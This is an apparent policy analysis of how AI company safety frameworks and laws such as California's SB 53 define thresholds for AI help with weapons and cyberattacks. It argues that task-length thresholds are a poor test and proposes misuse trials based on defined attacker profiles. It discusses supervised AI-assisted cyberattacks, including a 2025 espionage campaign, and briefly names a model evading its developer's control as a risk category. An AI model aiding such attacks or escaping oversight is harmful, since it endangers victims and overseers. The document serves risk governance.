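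Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by uplift. Its first framework, in May 2024, had one cyber threshold for enabling an amateur to carry out severe attacks and another for fully automating opportunistic attacks. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has a single threshold for uplift that adds severe harm. This threshold can apply whether or not a person supervises the attack.

| Company and date of framework | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
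|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help to people with basic training, or to a well-resourced team | No threshold in this policy | Automation of all research staff, or doubled progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Help to novices or experts, or full automation | Mostly automation | Help to every researcher, then full automation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help to attackers with low to medium resources | Help to attackers | Accelerated progress, or automation of a research team |

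The weapons thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps people, because much of the work of making a weapon is physical. AI can already do most of the work of a cyberattack, so a company can reasonably treat automation as the danger. But a threshold that requires an attack to run "without human intervention" would not cover the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people approved the move to breaking in and decided what to take. OpenAI's High threshold could still cover a similar operation, because full automation is only one of its examples of how a model might remove limits on scale.

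In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the Critical definition and said the company couldn't rule out that its Astra model met it. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed that it did. *Path to Astra* described the ability as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than the definition's "without human intervention". For example, an attacker who approves three decisions in a day is intervening but isn't guiding each step. OpenAI may only have meant to simplify the definition, but the new wording better matches what attackers do.

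OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company had already decided to replace the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building.

### Where task length does appear

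Anthropic's early policies came closest to using task length as a threshold. The first version, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The company tested for it with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this level of autonomy didn't by itself require stricter safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

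OpenAI's 2025 framework classes "Long-range Autonomy" as an area for research. The term means the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. It judged that long-range autonomy didn't yet meet these conditions. If a model reaches High on any risk that has these levels, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment.

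Both policies treat task length mainly as a warning about AI systems acting alone. OpenAI's category could also include attacks that a person delegates to an AI. Neither company made long unattended work a condition for concern about AI helping a novice with a weapon.

### A supervised attack under California law

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, took effect in January 2026. An analysis for the California Assembly calls it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Developers that use very large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, along with a report on each model they release.

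The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
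- evade the control of its developer or user

The weapons clause therefore depends on the quality of the help. A ten-minute answer could qualify even if a person did all the remaining work. The definition also excludes information that people can get in a similar form from other sources, so the weapons test is similar to a test of uplift. The cyberattack clause depends instead on who keeps the work going.

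On a plain reading, a cyberattack that a person supervises falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. If attackers used an AI system as the 2025 espionage group did and caused $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that the attack was supervised because people approved each phase. The automated attacks on French websites had no such approvals, so they would fit the clause if they had caused enough damage.

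The law doesn't define "meaningful", and a court might decide that some human approvals don't count, such as those of a novice who accepts whatever an agent proposes. Under that reading, the clause would cover attacks by people who don't understand what the system is doing but exclude attacks by experts who check every step, even though the experts may be more dangerous.

The gap is smaller for the most capable models. SB 53 concerns foreseeable risks, so a developer whose model could attack a large organisation unattended has to consider that risk, even if most attackers would supervise the model. Safeguards against unattended attacks would probably help against supervised ones too. The gap matters more for models that can't complete an attack alone but can greatly speed up a skilled attacker. It also affects which incidents developers must report, because one of the law's main reporting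 categories is harm from a catastrophic risk.

Companies can choose to cover more than the definition requires. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 covers cyber offence in general, although its separate voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. But a company that dropped supervised attacks from its framework could cite the definition to argue that it was following the law.

Legislators had some reason to limit which help with cyberattacks the law covers. Many attackers use AI for ordinary coding, so a clause that covered any help could apply to almost every capable model. Legislators could have avoided this by requiring expert-level assistance with a cyberattack, as they did for weapons.

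### New York and the European Union

Company frameworks influenced laws including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 divided harms much as California did. It covered mass harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon if a developer's model had caused or materially enabled that harm. It covered other crimes only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention", so a supervised cyberattack would have been hard to bring under the bill, as under California's law. New York's governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that bring it closer to California's law.

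The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't have this gap. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. It defines cyber risk as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing the impact they can achieve. Its examples include automated attacks, but the definition also covers attacks that involve a person. The weapons section also refers to lowering barriers.

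The code treats loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, as a separate risk. It also lists long-horizon planning among the abilities developers should consider when identifying sources of risk. Task length is therefore one piece of evidence under the code, and a developer can't dismiss a misuse risk just because a model's horizon is short.

### Two errors of a horizon threshold

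Phrases such as "significantly help" are difficult to apply. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes cyber thresholds as hard to set and test.

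A time horizon would at least replace these words with a number, but a company that used it as a threshold for misuse would make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a company tightens its safeguards only for models with horizons above 10 hours. It would tighten them for a model that has a 60-hour horizon on software but gives poor laboratory advice, and not for a model that has a one-hour horizon but is excellent at diagnosing failed experiments.

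In the earlier example of three barriers, raising an attacker's chance at the hardest one from 10% to 50% made success five times as likely. If that barrier is practical laboratory skill, model A could provide that increase, while model B might add nothing. Yet the company would release model A without extra safeguards and restrict model B.

A one-hour threshold could give the same false reassurance about real models. It would not have flagged Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon on cyber tasks was only 16 minutes, yet attackers were already using models from the same period in the 2025 espionage campaign. METR's 2024 estimate that a score below one hour made catastrophe unlikely applied only to autonomous systems.

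The opposite error is to flag a model that adds little to harm. A longer horizon might have let the French advertising agency's network write more articles, but those articles would still have lacked readers. When a model is flagged by mistake, legitimate users lose access and the company has to pay for safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models takes roughly 20% extra computing power. That expense may be justified for models that could attack on their own, but not for models that are only good at long, harmless software projects.

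Changing the cut-off wouldn't solve the problem, because the horizon an attacker needs depends on how well they can check results. In the bookshop example, a person who notices 99% of failures needs a horizon of 2.3 hours, and one who notices none needs about 220 hours. A cut-off of 22 hours would be almost ten times too high for the first person and ten times too low for the second.

Measurement error and rapid progress add to the difficulty. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20, so the data couldn't show which side of an eight-hour threshold the model was on. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will take about seven months to pass a threshold set at four times the current best horizon, whether or not they have become more useful to attackers.

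### A reason to test further

Task horizons still give some indication of misuse risk, because an attacker needs less money and fewer helpers when a model can work alone for longer. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked its models' growing cyber abilities partly to their working autonomously for longer, which makes brute-force attacks easier. Its models' score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach its High level.

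Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint suggests a sensible way to use task horizons. A long horizon can be a reason to run more tests, such as trials of delegated attacks, without automatically triggering stricter safeguards. A company should still test whether a model's advice helps attackers, even if the model's horizon is short. Under this rule, a false alarm leads only to extra testing, and a short horizon can't create false reassurance.

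Horizons on cyber tasks would be more useful for this purpose than horizons on general software work. They are also more closely related to the harm, although they still measure what a model does alone rather than how much it helps a skilled attacker.

### Which attacker?

An estimate of misuse has to specify an attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers describe the attacker before they test a model. The description covers the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

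Zhang calls the last part the attacker's "time horizon", meaning how long the attacker can keep going, not how long a task an AI system can do. The two can differ greatly, because a patient attacker can spend six months using a system that handles one-hour tasks.

An attacker's time and money should also affect how a developer scores a test. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can make five has a 23% chance of at least one success, and one who can make 100 has a 99.4% chance. A developer who reports only one of these figures has assumed, perhaps without noticing, how many attempts an attacker can make.

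Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the twelve published frameworks as of April 2026. They varied widely:

| Company | Attacker in weapons thresholds | Attacker in cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | Someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
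| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |
| Microsoft | People with some scientific education, up to a doctorate | People with low skill, up to well-resourced experts |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic technical training, and experts | Professional hackers, among others |
| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia | No description | No description |

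Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, gives the most complete description of a cyber attacker, covering education, time and money, which is enough to design a trial. A phrase like "low to medium resources" is too vague for that, because two testers could choose very different people and both claim to have followed the framework.

Meta uses task length to measure how much a model saves attackers. Its cyber threshold compares a model with expert human teams on searches that would take them a month or more on average, and depends on whether the model makes the search much cheaper or faster. A threshold like this could apply whether an attacker supervises the model or lets it work alone, because both can save people time.

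Anthropic has become more specific since Zhang's survey. In April, its example of an attacker who might develop a new weapon was a "moderately resourced" team backed by experts. The July policy describes a programme with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top universities. Its baseline for the model's contribution is a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available in 2021.

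Fixed baselines make it easier to compare models over several years. But if search engines or freely available AI models improve, a new model adds less to what an attacker could do anyway, while its measured uplift over the tools of 2021 stays the same. A company needs the fixed baseline to see how much total danger has grown and a current baseline to see how much one release adds.

Companies that publish model weights for anyone to download most need a clear description of attackers, because they can't withdraw a model or monitor its users if they later discover that they described the wrong attacker. Zhang notes that major developers of these models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published such descriptions.

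Zhang's six parts leave out the share of failures the attacker notices, which matters most in the bookshop example. Prior knowledge is a rough substitute for it. A trial could measure the share directly by giving participants some faulty answers and counting how many they catch.

### Measuring misuse directly

The best replacement for a horizon threshold would be a trial that specifies the attacker and uses a harmless project resembling the dangerous one. A developer might recruit people with undergraduate science degrees, give them a set budget and six months, and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Zhang compares writing down these choices beforehand to the analysis plans that medical researchers publish before a trial, which make disappointing results harder to reinterpret.

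Trials like the biology ones can be expensive when few participants succeed. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. At the Active Site trial's cost of roughly $12,400 per participant, both groups together would cost nearly $11 million. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes only about 80 people in each group. Trials are therefore cheaper when participants already have a fair chance of success, which is another reason to test people with partial expertise, though the results wouldn't apply to novices.

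A second measure would be the human time needed per successful project. If a person spends *h* hours on each attempt and succeeds with probability *q*, the average is

$$T=\frac{h}{q}$$

Suppose an attacker without AI needs 1,000 hours per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, which averages 50,000 hours per success. With step-by-step help from a short-horizon system, each attempt might take 400 hours and succeed 4% of the time, which averages 10,000 hours per success. A long-horizon agent might need only 10 hours of a person's time per attempt and succeed 0.1% of the time, which also averages 10,000 hours per success. Both systems make the attacker's time five times as productive, though their horizons could differ by a factor of a hundred.

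This measure includes the time a person spends writing requests and checking results, which METR's tests leave out. It also makes it easier to compare help with weapons to delegated cyberattacks. But developers would have to estimate it from harmless projects, and it wouldn't show how much damage a success would do.

The average also wouldn't suit every attacker. The agent in the example needs about 1,000 attempts per success. A thief who attacks websites automatically can make that many, but someone who needs rare materials for each attempt can't. An attacker with only one chance would be 40 times more likely to succeed with the short-horizon system, which succeeds 4% of the time rather than 0.1%. A trial should therefore report the chance of success and the hours separately, and state how many attempts the specified attacker could make.
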